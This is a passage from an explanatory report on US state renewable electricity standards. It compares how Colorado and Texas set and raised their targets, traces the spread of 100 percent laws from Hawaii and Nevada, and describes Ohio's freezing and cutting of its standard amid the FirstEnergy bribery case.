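| 2008–2010 | 3 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 2011–2014 | 6 percent | 10 percent | 12 percent |
| 2015–2019 | 10 percent | 15 percent | 20 percent |
| 2020 onward | 10 percent | 20 percent | 30 percent |

Xcel's renewable share was 10 percent in 2007, which already met the new law's requirements through 2014. To reach 20 percent by 2020, it had to add about 0.8 percentage points a year, roughly the pace Amendment 37 had required from 2004. The law also counted each renewable megawatt-hour from a Colorado plant as 1.25, so a utility that bought only in-state renewable power could meet the 20 percent target with 16 percent.

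Xcel could also earn a regulated return on plants it owned, as California's utilities could. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Renewable energy standard* (2018) let a utility own, without bidding against other developers, up to a quarter of the renewable supply it added after March 27, 2007, when the new law took effect. The utility's costs had to be reasonable by market standards. If it could show significant benefits to the state, such as jobs, it could own up to half.

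Suppose a higher target leads a utility to add 1,000 megawatts of wind power at $1.7 million per megawatt. If the utility owned a quarter of that, its 250 megawatts would cost $425 million and, at an 8 percent return, earn $34 million in the first year. If it owned half, it would earn $68 million. If it bought all the power under contract, it would earn no return.

The statute made these investments safer in other ways. It directed regulators to consider letting a utility earn a return while a plant was still under construction. The 2010 law added a presumption that spending under an approved plan was prudent, which made it harder for regulators to stop a utility from passing the cost on to customers. Xcel also backed a companion bill in 2007 that let utilities charge customers for new transmission lines as they built them. Xcel estimated the increase at about 31 cents on an average monthly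 bill of $58, according to Colorado Capitol Report's *New energy future touted in legislative* (2007).

The limit on customers' bills also protected Xcel, because a utility that hit the limit before it reached its target paid no penalty. The 2007 law set the limit at 2 percent, or $1.16 on that $58 bill, up from 50 cents under Amendment 37. Only the extra cost of renewable power over conventional alternatives counted toward the limit, so it allowed more renewable power as wind became cheaper.

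For a utility that sells 30 million megawatt-hours for $2.5 billion a year, the limit is $50 million. If renewable power costs $10 more per megawatt-hour than the alternative, $50 million covers the extra cost of 5 million megawatt-hours, or 17 percent of sales. If it costs $5 more, the same amount covers 33 percent.

It is hard to say which of these terms mattered most to Xcel. Amendment 37 had already promised incentives for utilities to invest in renewable plants that saved customers money, and Xcel opposed it anyway. The right to own plants without bidding was new in 2007, so it is more likely to have mattered. But Xcel had also learned over two years that it could buy a lot of wind power without trouble.

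The cooperatives also changed sides, and shareholder profit can't explain why, because cooperatives have no shareholders. Two had opted out of Amendment 37, but in 2007 cooperatives helped write the new bill. It required them to get 10 percent of their electricity from renewables by 2020 and limited the effect on their members' bills to 1 percent, according to Colorado Capitol Report (2007). Ritter told a state Senate committee that "the very industries that opposed Amendment 37" now supported doubling the standard (testimony reprinted in Bill Ritter Watch, 2007). Low costs and protective terms seem to have been enough to win the cooperatives' support, at least for a 10 percent requirement.

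### From 20 to 30 percent

Xcel said in February 2010 that it would support a 30 percent target, and Ritter signed it into law in March. The law raised the target by 10 percentage points and kept the 2020 deadline. It also replaced the solar requirement with one that several kinds of small-scale generation could meet, set at 3 percent of sales by 2020.

Colorado's legislature raised the required percentage of renewable electricity by half but kept the 2 percent limit on what the requirement could add to customers' bills. The U.S. Department of Energy's *HB 10-1001* summary (2015) lists three ways the law stretched the existing money. Two of them were letting regulators cut the $2-per-watt rebate for solar panels once the market no longer needed it and letting utilities borrow against future years' collections from customers.

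The two increases had different political support. Two Democrats and two Republicans sponsored the 2007 bill, while the 2010 bill passed the Senate 21 to 13. A 2013 law raised the requirement for large cooperatives from 10 to 20 percent. The law had no bipartisan support, and rural utilities pressed the governor to veto it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Bill passed increasing renewable energy standard for rural cooperatives in Colorado*. By then Xcel was on track for 30 percent and had announced it would buy 550 megawatts of wind power on price alone, as ENR's *New Bill Expands Colorado's Renewable-Energy Standard* reported.

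Colorado offers some evidence of policy feedback. Vestas, a Danish wind turbine manufacturer, was choosing a site for its first North American factory while the legislature was considering the 2007 bill. Ritter said its executives were very interested in the bill, and the company brought nearly 500 jobs to the town of Windsor. The factory gave the state a large employer with an interest in the next increase, though it came too late to help win the one in 2007.

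Colorado has not raised Xcel's renewable percentage since 2010, but a later law requires the company to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 80 percent from 2005 levels by 2030 and to seek 100 percent clean electricity by 2050. The renewable standard survived a challenge in federal court.

### Texas sets its target in megawatts

Texas enacted its standard in 1999 as part of Senate Bill 7, which opened the retail electricity market to competition. The standard required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity by 2009, on top of the 880 megawatts the state already had. David Hurlbut, a former economist at the state's utility commission, argues in *A Look Behind the Texas Renewable Portfolio Standard* (2008) that the standard would probably not have passed on its own. Including it won environmental groups' support for the larger bill, and utilities' polls had found that customers would pay slightly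 more for renewable power. Lawmakers exempted cooperatives and city-owned utilities unless they chose to join the competitive market, which left out about 23 percent of the state's electricity use.

The commission turned megawatts into certificates with a formula:

**Certificates owed = required megawatts × share of full output that plants typically achieve × 8,760 hours**

The state's retailers together owed about 6.1 million certificates, based on 2,000 megawatts of capacity and an assumed output of 35 percent of that capacity. The 35 percent figure caused conflict because overloaded power lines were forcing wind farms to cut production. A recalculation in 2003 gave 27 percent, but the commission kept the old figure after wind developers petitioned for a change. Retailers sued and won, and the correction cut their total requirement for 2005 by about a quarter.

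A target in megawatts also becomes less demanding as electricity use grows. In a state that uses 300 million megawatt-hours a year, 5,000 megawatts of wind averaging 35 percent of full output supplies 5.1 percent. If use rises to 450 million, the same wind farms supply 3.4 percent. Under a percentage standard, suppliers would have to add capacity to keep the share at 5.1 percent.

### The 2005 increase and the power lines

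In early 2005 Texas was on course to meet its 2009 target by the end of the year. The legislature passed a bill, sponsored by Republicans in both chambers, that raised the target to 5,000 megawatts of new capacity by 2015 and added a non-binding target of 10,000 megawatts for 2025. The Senate approved the bill 29 to 0. The House approved it 91 to 14, according to Public Citizen's *Texas Legislature Boosts State's Renewable Energy Goal* (2005).

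According to the House Research Organization's *Expanding the state's renewable energy portfolio standard program* (2005), some supporters of renewable power thought the new target was too low, citing estimates that Texas would have 8,000 megawatts by 2015 anyway. They asked for 10,880. Both figures include the 880 megawatts that predated the standard; counted the same way, the legal requirement was 5,880. Earlier that year, the House had voted 101 to 37 for 7,880 megawatts by 2017, but that bill died in conference committee.

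For wind developers, the bill's provisions on power lines may have mattered more than its renewable target. Around McCamey in West Texas, developers had built 755 megawatts of wind farms on a system that could carry about 400. Regulators had to find that a new line would be used before they could let a utility charge customers for it, but developers could not finance a wind farm without a line. Developers also had to post a bond for the line's cost and might wait five to seven years to get it back.

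The 2005 law let the commission designate "competitive renewable energy zones" and approve transmission lines to them before anyone built wind farms there. Utilities could recover the cost of the lines through electricity rates. In ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas, all customers share transmission costs, so a developer no longer had to cover the cost of a line in advance.

Companies that owned gas plants had reason to oppose more wind. In the Texas wholesale market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price for all of them. Wind farms cost almost nothing to run, so on windy days they displace the most expensive plant, and the price falls for every generator. Hurlbut estimates that 2,000 megawatts of wind lowers wholesale costs by roughly half a billion dollars a year, or about 3 percent.

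One of the largest retailers and a group of large industrial customers, some of which generated power and sold the surplus, backed an amendment to the 2005 bill. The amendment counted customers' voluntary purchases of renewable power toward the mandate, so a household that paid extra for wind power would only have reduced the amount retailers had to buy. The bill's supporters accepted this provision to save the rest of the bill, and the legislature repealed the provision two years later.

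### What happens when the market passes a target

Texas had about 3,100 megawatts of renewable capacity at the start of 2007. The standard required 1,400 that year, and Hurlbut expected voluntary buyers to use another 350, which left a surplus of about 1,350. Retailers could choose among sellers with spare certificates, so prices fell. The standard cost customers about 7 cents per megawatt-hour, compared with nearly $6 for the supplier in the worked example at the start.

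Once there is a lasting surplus of certificates, developers can't count on earning much from the mandate, and raising the requirement slightly would only use up spare certificates. The standard still guarantees a minimum if plants close or construction stops, but it no longer determines how much gets built.

Barbose finds that Texas met its final binding target in 2008, seven years early, and counts all later growth in the state as outside the standard. Texas passed the 10,000-megawatt target in 2009. From 1999 to 2017 it added 26,045 megawatts, nearly all of it wind. That was more than five times the binding requirement, according to Carbon Solutions Group's *SREC Markets*, which draws on the grid operator's compliance report.

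Renewable power can therefore keep growing after a mandate stops rising. In Texas, that growth also had government support. Developers received a federal tax credit, and regulators could approve transmission lines to windy areas in advance. The tax credit was available in every state, and some had better wind than Texas, so Hurlbut credits the early standard and easy access to the Texas grid with drawing developers there first. The standard stopped binding in 2008, so it can explain at most how the industry got started.

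### Texas declines to go further

Senator Troy Fraser, who sponsored the 2005 law, had promised to consider a higher target if wind power remained cost-effective. Wind did remain cost-effective, but the legislature never raised the target again. A 2007 proposal for a separate requirement for sources other than wind also failed. It might have made the standard binding again by creating demand for solar power.

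Hurlbut argued for stopping because a modest mandate, unlike an ambitious one, left room for customers to buy renewable power by choice, and competition for those customers would lower prices. Peacock (2010), in *Texas' Renewable Energy Experiment*, went further and called for the state to eliminate the standard, arguing that its costs were high and its results poor.

The Texas legislature ended the state's renewable mandate in 2023 through House Bill 1500, a broad law on the utility commission and the power market. The law kept a requirement for solar power alone until September 1, 2025, according to a summary of the commission's work published by UTCLE, the University of Texas law school's continuing education programme. The phase-out was meant to soften the effect on solar certificates, according to a lobbying group's session report, also published by UTCLE. The voluntary certificate market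 remained in place.

Organised opponents forced the freeze in Ohio, where the standard still required utilities to add renewable power. In Texas, repeal removed a rule that had stopped affecting construction 15 years earlier, so few companies had much to lose. The Texas Senate went further in 2025, passing three bills that renewable energy advocates said would make plants harder to build and run, but none reached a final vote in the House (Utility Dive, 2025).

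### What differed between the two states

| | Colorado | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the standard | Ballot measure, 2004 | Market restructuring law, 1999 |
| Party in control when targets rose | Democratic | Republican |
| Form of the target | Percentage of sales | Megawatts of capacity |
| Companies with the obligation | Mainly regulated utilities that could own plants | Competing retailers, separate from generation |
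| Main companies that stood to gain from an increase | Xcel, wind and solar developers | Wind developers |

Party control explains some of the difference. Republicans controlled both chambers in Colorado when the last of Spradley's bills failed, and Democrats won both in the election in which voters approved Amendment 37. But a Republican legislature in Texas raised its target almost without opposition in 2005, so Republican control alone did not prevent an increase. Colorado's votes in 2010 and 2013 suggest that the parties may have moved further apart later.

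Colorado's first mandate came from a ballot measure, an option Texas voters lack because their state has no statewide initiative process. Colorado's legislature enacted the later increases itself, so the ballot measure doesn't explain them. The measure may have mattered mainly because it made Xcel buy wind power and discover that the target was easy to meet.

Whether the target was set in megawatts or as a percentage of sales probably mattered least. If Texas had required 5 percent of sales, and electricity use had grown by half as in the example above, suppliers would have needed about 7,300 megawatts instead of 5,000. The state had more than three times the larger amount by 2017.

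The best explanation is who stood to profit from a higher target. In Colorado, the largest utility could earn a return on new plants and pass its costs to customers. Texas had split its investor-owned utilities into separate companies for generation, power lines and retail sales, so the retailers that had to buy certificates could not earn a regulated return on wind farms. The retailers asked regulators for smaller requirements, while wind developers asked for larger ones. After 2008 the developers had less reason to fight for the standard, since they were building far more than it required.

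Colorado and Texas differ in too many ways for comparing them to settle the matter, but Colorado's cooperatives are a useful check. They operated under the same governor as Xcel and in much the same market conditions, but had no shareholders who could profit from new plants. The cooperatives accepted a 10 percent target in 2007 and resisted an increase to 20 percent in 2013, whereas Xcel supported both increases in its own target.

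Competition between states played a smaller part. Environment Colorado, an advocacy group, welcomed the 2010 bill as a step toward being "the best in the West", and Colorado did compete for factories. But the turbine manufacturer Clipper told the state Senate's committee in 2007 that it had chosen Iowa because the state was close to buyers and utilities there supported expanding wind power voluntarily. The committee also heard how Texas planned its power lines, and that year Colorado adopted a similar system of energy zones. If Colorado took the idea from Texas, it was learning from that state's policy, not competing with it. Colorado's target was already 10 percent of electricity when the Texas target came to about 5 percent, so Colorado had no need to match it.

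## Hawaii and the spread of 100 percent targets

Lawmakers in California, Colorado and Texas seem to have paid little attention to other states' targets when they raised their own. Supporters of 100 percent targets talked about other states much more. Supporters in Hawaii wanted their state to be first in the country, and a witness showed Nevada senators a chart of the states that had overtaken theirs. If states competed over renewable targets, the 100 percent laws are a likely place to find evidence of it.

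### Why Hawaii went first

Hawaii makes most of its electricity from imported oil. When Governor David Ige signed the 100 percent law on June 8, 2015, he said the state spent roughly $5 billion a year on foreign oil, according to the Office of the Governor of Hawaii's *Governor Ige signs bill setting 100 percent renewable energy goal* (2015). Most of the oil went to transport. Electricity accounted for about 28 percent of petroleum use, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Legislature sets goal of 100% renewables by 2045*. At that share, electricity would account for about $1.4 billion of the spending. Representative Chris Lee, the Democrat who introduced the bill, said renewable plants in Hawaii already produced cheaper power than new fossil fuel plants.

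Hawaii already had the highest target of any state, 40 percent by 2030, and its largest utility was ahead of schedule. The table compares the old law with an April 2015 draft and the final text of the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Renewable Standards* (2015).

| Deadline | Old law | April draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 25 percent | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| 2030 | 40 percent | 60 percent | 40 percent |
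| 2035 | None | 70 percent | None |
| 2040 | None | None | 70 percent |
| 2045 | None | 100 percent | 100 percent |

Hawaiian Electric, which serves every large island except Kauai, objected more to the interim targets than to the final one. Scott Seu, a vice president, told the Hawaii State Legislature in April that the company supported an "aspirational" goal of 100 percent by 2050. He opposed the higher requirements for 2020 and 2030, which he wanted to leave to a 2018 regulatory review. Yet the company had reached 21.3 percent in 2014, and its own plan showed more than 65 percent by 2030. Seu replied that regulators were still reviewing the plan. Two months earlier, he had said the company was comfortable with 75 percent by 2035 (Cocke 2015, *Clean Energy Advocates Push for 100 Percent Renewables*).

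Hawaii's lawmakers gave the company most of what it wanted on timing. They dropped the 60 percent step and moved the 70 percent step from 2035 to 2040. They set the 100 percent deadline at 2045, halfway between the company's 2050 and the 2040 sought by Blue Planet Foundation (2015), the main group campaigning for the bill. The law requires suppliers to add about 1 percentage point a year in the 2020s, 3 a year in the 2030s and 6 a year from 2040 to 2045. The April draft would have required 3 points a year in the 2020s, 2 a year from 2030 to 2035 and 3 a year after that.

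The House passed the bill 50 to 1 and the Senate 24 to 1, and Hawaiian Electric attended the supporters' event at the Capitol that day. Large hotels had fought an early version because it restricted new on-site fossil fuel generators. Hawaiian Electric wanted that restriction because hotels that made their own power would buy less from the company, but the final law left it out. Kauai's electric cooperative expected to reach 40 percent renewable electricity by the end of 2015, up from about 5 percent in 2009. It suggested that lawmakers put the 100 percent goal in a resolution instead of a law.

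Hawaii's campaigners and politicians cared about the state's rank. Blue Planet Foundation promised the country's most aggressive standard, and Lee said Hawaii was "raising the bar for the rest of the country". The best evidence of rivalry is a later Blue Planet press release, which noted that California was considering two bills for 50 percent by 2030. Either would have taken the lead from Hawaii.

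The cost of oil better explains Hawaii's target than competition with other states does, because it gave Hawaii a reason to act whatever other states did. Hawaii could have kept its lead with a target of 55 or 60 percent, and it had little business to win from California by going further. Its grids connect to no other state, so a wind farm in California can't supply Honolulu. Ige pointed to this isolation when he called the law a commitment to self-reliance, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. State officials did hope the target would attract companies that wanted to test new technology.

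### Twelve more laws, 2019 to 2024

California passed SB 100, its 100 percent clean electricity law, in September 2018. Five states followed in 2019, according to the Sierra Club's *100% clean energy movement keeps moving forward* (2019), which estimated that 28 percent of Americans then lived in places committed to 100 percent clean electricity.

The table lists Hawaii's law and 12 later ones. Most of the new targets come from DSIRE, and those for Michigan and Vermont come from Barbose (2024), *U.S. State Renewables Portfolio & Clean Electricity Standards*. The last column gives the year Democrats gained control of the governorship and both legislative chambers.

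| Place | Year | Previous target (percent) | New target (percent) | Party control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 2015 | 40 by 2030 | 100 renewable by 2045 | Democratic since 2010 |
| District of Columbia | 2019 | 50 by 2032 | 100 renewable by 2032 | Democratic throughout |
| New Mexico | 2019 | 20 by 2020 | 80 renewable by 2040, 100 clean by 2045 | Democratic since 2019 |
| Nevada | 2019 | 25 by 2025 | 50 renewable by 2030, goal of 100 clean by 2050 | Democratic since 2019 |
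| Washington | 2019 | 15 by 2020 | 100 clean by 2045 | Democratic since 2017 |
| New York | 2019 | 50 by 2030 | 70 renewable by 2030, 100 clean by 2040 | Democratic since 2019 |
| Virginia | 2020 | Voluntary goal of 15 by 2025 | 100 renewable by 2045 or 2050, depending on the utility | Democratic since 2020 |
| Oregon | 2021 | 50 by 2040 | 100 clean by 2040 | Democratic since 2013 |
| Illinois | 2021 | 25 by 2025 | 50 renewable by 2040, 100 clean by 2050 | Democratic since 2019 |
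| Rhode Island | 2022 | 38.5 by 2035 | 100 renewable by 2033 | Democratic since 2013 |
| Minnesota | 2023 | 25 by 2025 for most utilities | 55 renewable by 2035, 100 clean by 2040 | Democratic since 2023 |
| Michigan | 2023 | 15 by 2021 | 60 renewable by 2035, 100 clean by 2040 | Democratic since 2023 |
| Vermont | 2024 | 75 by 2032 | 100 renewable by 2030 for most utilities | Democratic legislature, Republican governor |

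### Nevada, from veto to unanimous vote

In June 2017 Nevada's legislature passed a bill for 40 percent renewable power by 2030. The vote was 35 to 7 in the Assembly and 12 to 9 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *NV AB206* (2017). Governor Brian Sandoval, a Republican, vetoed it. He wrote that the increase was very popular and that "under different circumstances I would support this bill", as Recharge reported.

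Sandoval was concerned about a ballot question due in 2018 that would have opened Nevada's retail electricity market to competition. He thought the state should know who would be selling the power before it raised the standard. Casino companies and their trade group, the Nevada Resort Association, also opposed the bill. NV Energy, the main utility, was neutral but suggested it could not comply without changes.

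Supporters then put Question 6 to the voters, proposing to write a standard of 50 percent renewable electricity by 2030 into the state constitution. A group funded by the billionaire Tom Steyer spent more than $10 million on the measure. It won 59 percent of the vote in November 2018, according to The Nevada Independent's *Sisolak signs 'milestone' bill increasing Renewable Portfolio Standard to 50 percent* (2019). In the same election, the proposal to open the electricity market failed, and Steve Sisolak, a Democrat who supported the higher standard, became governor.

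Nevada's constitution requires voters to approve such an amendment twice, so Question 6 could not take effect before 2020. Senator Chris Brooks, who had sponsored the 2017 bill, didn't want to wait. His new bill, SB 358, required 50 percent by 2030 and passed in April 2019 by 21 to 0 in the Senate and 40 to 0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *NV SB358* (2019). Sisolak signed it on Earth Day. Voters approved Question 6 again in 2020, with 57.9 percent in favour, according to GameTimePA's *2020 Nevada Question 6* (2020). Their approval made the 50 percent requirement harder to repeal than an ordinary law.

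SB 358 also benefited the utility, NV Energy, much as Colorado's bill had benefited Xcel. NV Energy had just won approval to add more than 1,000 megawatts of solar power and 100 megawatts of batteries. The bill made it easier for the company to build and own renewable plants, and one of the state's electrical workers' unions supported it for that reason. The bill also counted power from existing hydroelectric plants, including Hoover Dam, toward the target. Regulators could not fine a supplier before 2030 unless it missed its target three years in a row.

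The casinos accepted the 50 percent target too. Some of them had left NV Energy or were applying to leave, and the new law made their power suppliers meet the higher standard. The Resort Association disputed only how long those companies could keep using credits for saving energy. In 2019 a utility could use these credits to meet a fifth of its obligation, so a 20 percent target required only 16 percent renewable power. With the credits gone, the 2030 target requires the full 50 percent, about three times as much, although some of that can come from newly eligible hydropower.

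Several supporters compared Nevada with other states. Robert Johnston of Western Resource Advocates told senators that 15 states and the District of Columbia had higher standards and that SB 358 would put Nevada in the top ten, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Growth and Infrastructure* (2019). The local Sierra Club said Nevada had "fallen behind many states". At the signing, Sisolak said numerous states had overtaken Nevada and that it would now "reclaim our clean energy role", according to the Nevada Appeal's *Nevada Gov. Steve Sisolak signs bill raising renewable energy mandate*. A rural chamber of commerce argued that places with more renewable power had an advantage in attracting investment.

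This is direct evidence that rank mattered to people in Nevada, or at least that they expected it to persuade senators. There is less reason to think that rank determined the target. The 50 percent figure came from Question 6 and left Nevada well behind Hawaii and California, which had already committed to 100 percent. Sisolak said he would probably have signed a bill for 60 percent or more. The main economic argument at the hearing was that Nevada's sunshine could replace gas from other states, which would have been true whatever targets those states had.

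The change of governor probably did more, because a Democrat who supported a higher standard would likely have signed the 2017 bill. But the vote on the electricity market had also removed Sandoval's stated objection, so he might have signed the 2019 bill himself. The change of governor does not explain why the Senate vote went from 12–9 to unanimous. The result of Question 6 and the support of NV Energy and the casinos are more likely reasons.

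### Did later states try to beat earlier ones?

Few laws set a 100 percent deadline earlier than all previous ones, which suggests that states were not racing to be fastest. Of the 12 laws after California's, only two did so: the District of Columbia's, with a deadline of 2032, and Vermont's, with 2030. Excluding the District, there were three, in New York, Rhode Island and Vermont. New Mexico and Washington matched California's 2045. Oregon, Minnesota and Michigan matched New York's 2040, while Nevada and Illinois chose 2050.

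Vermont also needed a smaller increase than most states to reach 100 percent. Its previous standard, enacted in 2015, already required 75 percent by 2032, as the EIA's *Hawaii and Vermont set high renewable portfolio standard targets* (2015) noted. Vermont enacted that standard three days after Ige signed Hawaii's, so it was almost certainly not responding to Hawaii's signing.

The repeated use of 2040 and 2045 looks more like imitation than competition, though legislators may just like round numbers. States also had organised ways to copy one another. The National Caucus of Environmental Legislators added Hawaii's law to an online handbook of bill texts, letters of support and vote counts (NCEL's *Landmark Legislation*). The Clean Energy States Alliance's *100% Clean Energy Collaborative* brings together states with 100 percent goals to share what they have learned, and gives technical help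 to states considering one. States would have little reason to share this knowledge if they saw their targets as a way to take business from each other.

The lobbying firm MultiState called renewable targets "a competitive tool" for attracting companies that want clean power, but it also expected corporate demand to push states toward renewables whether or not they had a standard. According to Barbose, corporate contracts and similar purchases by individual customers accounted for 33 percent of the renewable capacity added nationally in 2025. A state can therefore attract these buyers without a high target, as Texas has.

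### What the states had in common

All 12 places had Democratic legislatures, and six of them (New Mexico, Nevada, New York, Virginia, Minnesota and Michigan) passed their laws in the first year after Democrats gained full control. A simple explanation is that Democrats already wanted higher targets and passed them once they had the votes. Vermont's Republican governor vetoed the 2024 law, but the legislature had enough votes to override him.

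Cheaper solar and wind power helps explain why 100 percent laws became common around 2019. Solar power cost 82 percent less that year than in 2010, and onshore wind 40 percent less, according to international figures that MultiState quotes. Leon's *Becoming More Aggressive* attributes states' higher targets partly to falling costs. But prices also fell in states that left their targets unchanged. Texas, Oklahoma and Iowa accounted for 62 percent of new wind capacity over the last decade, according to Carbon Brief's *How US renewable energy growth persists despite federal policy uncertainty*. Party control helps explain which states passed 100 percent laws.

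Utilities had often backed higher targets before the legislature did. NV Energy announced its support for 50 percent in 2018, and when Sisolak signed the law, the company said it had an "aspirational goal" of supplying 100 percent renewable power (NV Energy 2019). A company with such a goal has less reason to fight a mandate, particularly one that helps it build its own plants.

The effect of campaigns is harder to separate from that of rivalry between states. National groups worked for the same target in many places at once, and the Sierra Club kept a running count of the states and more than 130 cities that signed up. When legislators heard that their state had fallen behind, they often heard it from these groups. The campaigns could have produced both a wave of similar laws and talk of a race, even if legislators paid little attention to other states.

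### What a distant deadline costs

A legislator who votes in 2019 for a target in 2045 will probably have left office before suppliers have to meet it. Such votes may carry little political risk, in which case the jump to 100 percent exaggerates how much stricter the laws became. Hawaii's bill supports this view, since lawmakers kept the distant target but dropped the interim target of 60 percent by 2030.

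The law also excuses a Hawaii utility that misses a target after 2030 because it couldn't get enough renewable power "in a manner that is beneficial to Hawaii's economy" compared with fossil fuels. Even supporters had doubts about reaching 100 percent. Ulupono Initiative, a Hawaii investment company that backed the bill, said the final 10 to 20 percent would be very expensive with existing technology. Peter Crouch, an engineering dean who also championed the target, said, "Today I don't know whether we can do it" (Fairley (2015), in *Hawaii Says 'Aloha' to 100% Renewable Power*).

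This objection applies most to clean electricity standards. Barbose (2024) found that most set a first and a final target and require nothing in between. Some set only one distant target. The Western Interstate Energy Board's *Clean Energy Targets* describes Nevada's 2050 goal as "not a binding mandate".

Most of the 12 laws bind suppliers well before the final date. Nevada's renewable requirement rises in six steps from 22 percent in 2020 to 50 percent in 2030. New York requires 70 percent by 2030, Minnesota 55 percent by 2035 and Michigan 60 percent by 2035. New Mexico required 40 percent by 2025. Oregon and Washington have clean electricity targets for 2030, and Rhode Island and Vermont must reach 100 percent by the early 2030s. Illinois has a 2050 target, but its renewable standard, like Virginia's, already requires new supply.

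A distant target can also affect current decisions, because power plants last for decades. Suppose a utility in 2020 is considering a $400 million gas plant that could run for 40 years. It would normally recover about $10 million of the cost each year. If the law means the plant can't run after 2045, the utility must recover the cost in 25 years, at $16 million a year. Hawaii's legislature had this kind of decision in mind, since the state's utilities were about to sign long-term contracts for new imported fuels. The target affects such decisions only if the utility believes a later legislature will keep it.

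North Carolina dropped its 2030 clean electricity target but kept the one for 2050, which gives some reason to doubt that states will keep their targets. Other states will soon face similar choices. Barbose estimates that existing renewable and clean standards require about 70 terawatt-hours of new supply a year until 2030, compared with growth of about 20 terawatt-hours a year over the past five years.

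## Ohio, Arizona and other states that froze or repealed their standards

Ohio's legislature adopted a renewable standard almost unanimously in 2008, froze it in 2014 and cut it in 2019. West Virginia, Kansas, Montana and later Texas dropped their requirements, and Arizona's regulator voted to do the same in March 2026. Political scientists use the term "retrenchment" for the freezing, weakening or repeal of an enacted policy.

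At first, states rarely froze or repealed their standards. Hoffer's *Policy innovation and change* counted more than 207 legislative changes to state standards and voluntary goals between 1995 and 2014. Most made small adjustments or raised the requirement, and far fewer weakened it significantly.

### Ohio's target freezes, then falls

Ohio's 2008 law, Senate Bill 221, was mainly about electricity rates. A Republican legislature passed it, and Democratic governor Ted Strickland signed it. Its renewable standard was to rise to 12.5 percent in 2024, and suppliers had to get at least half of that power from in-state plants. Another 12.5 percent was to come from "advanced" sources such as new nuclear plants and cleaner coal.

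| Year | 2008 law | 2014 law | 2019 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.5 percent | 2.5 percent | |
| 2019 | 7.5 percent | 5.5 percent | 5.5 percent |
| 2024 | 12.5 percent | 10.5 percent | 7.5 percent |
| 2026 | 12.5 percent | 12.5 percent | 8.5 percent |
| 2027 | 12.5 percent | 12.5 percent | None |

Ohio froze its standard through the General Assembly's *Substitute Senate Bill Number 310* (2014), which had 18 sponsors, all Republicans. The bill held the renewable target at 2.5 percent for two years, then resumed the old increase of one percentage point a year. It also abolished the advanced energy requirement and let suppliers meet the whole renewable target with power from other states if they could show it was deliverable into Ohio.

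Ohio's freeze law set up a committee to study the mandates. In September 2015 the committee recommended extending the freeze indefinitely, according to EnergyBot's *Energy Efficiency Portfolio Standard* (2016). In December 2016 the legislature passed a milder bill that would have made the targets voluntary for two more years. Governor John Kasich, a Republican who had signed the first freeze, vetoed it, arguing that limiting the state's energy options would hurt its economic competitiveness.

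Kasich's veto is some evidence that competition for business can protect a standard. But he was defending a schedule already in law, and his successor, Mike DeWine, weakened it in July 2019 by signing House Bill 6. The bill cut the final target to 8.5 percent, when neighbouring Michigan already required 15 percent, and ended the requirement after 2026.

House Bill 6 also cut the annual increase required of suppliers by more than half, from one percentage point to about 0.4 (3 points over seven years). The standard covers roughly 90 percent of Ohio's electricity sales, so its score on Carley and Miller's stringency formula fell from 90 to about 39. California's first law scored 50.

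### The bribery case and what remains

House Bill 6 was mainly a rescue for power plants. It made customers pay about $150 million a year to support two nuclear plants owned by a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, one of Ohio's largest utilities, and it subsidised two old coal plants. Supporters said bills would still fall because the law also cut the renewable standard and ended the state's energy efficiency requirements, both of which customers paid for.

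FirstEnergy secretly gave about $60 million to a group controlled by Larry Householder, who used it to elect allies, become speaker of the House, pass the law and defeat an attempt to put it to a referendum. WOUB, an Ohio public broadcaster, reported that Householder and Matt Borges, a former chair of the state Republican Party, went to federal prison. Federal prosecutors called the scheme the largest bribery and corruption scandal in the state's history, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ohio’s future energy plan waiting on DeWine’s signature*.

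Legislators repealed the nuclear subsidies in 2021 and the coal subsidies in 2025, the second time with only a few votes against. They did not restore the renewable target. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio says the yearly requirements end with the 2026 compliance year, so suppliers will have no renewable requirement for power they sell from January 2027.

Ohio's standard is still binding for 2026. A supplier that falls short must make a compliance payment, and Ohio Administrative Code's *Rule 4901:1-40-08 Compliance payments* (2026) bars the supplier from passing the cost on to customers. A company officer must sign a statement promising that the supplier will not try to do so.

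### How a law loses its support

The political scientist Leah Stokes studied Ohio, Arizona, Kansas and Texas for her book *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020). She argues that when a complicated energy law passes, legislators and lobbyists often misjudge what it will do, a problem she calls the "fog of enactment". A utility may let a standard pass because it expects the cost to be small. Policy feedback then works against the law, because once the standard is in force, the utility finds out what it stands to lose and organises with others in the same position to weaken the law.

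The outcome then depends on how strong the new industry has become. Utilities usually begin with the advantage, since they have large, steady revenues and have dealt with the same legislators and regulators for decades. Renewable companies have a better chance if the law has given them several years to grow before the utilities mobilise, or if some utilities take their side. Opponents can lobby officials directly, and can also put pressure on them from outside by supporting primary challengers, paying for public campaigns and going to court.

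Bill Seitz, a Republican state senator who had voted for Ohio's 2008 law, became a leader of the effort to undo it. FirstEnergy's plants sold power in a competitive wholesale market, where cheap shale gas had already pushed prices down. Wind power and energy efficiency threatened to lower them further. A company that sells 50 million megawatt-hours a year loses $100 million in annual revenue for every $2 drop in the price per megawatt-hour.

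Ohio's renewable industry had little time to grow. The law was six years old when the legislature froze it, and the requirement had reached only 2.5 percent. Developers in Ohio then lost the half of the market that the law had reserved for them. In the same year, legislators began measuring the required distance between a wind turbine and its neighbours from the property line instead of the nearest house. This ruled out many sites and kept the industry, the standard's natural defender, small.

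The bribery case came to light after Stokes had published, so it adds new evidence for her view of utilities' political power. It is weaker evidence of why legislators lowered the renewable target, because FirstEnergy mainly wanted money for its nuclear plants. Legislators have also kept the lower target since the scandal, which suggests that many of them wanted it for their own reasons.

It is harder to show that anyone misunderstood the 2008 law. Utilities may have known what the standard required and accepted it in exchange for the law's terms on rates. Gas then became much cheaper, which made renewable power more expensive by comparison. Understanding the bill better would not have helped a legislator foresee that.

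### The national campaign and three repeals

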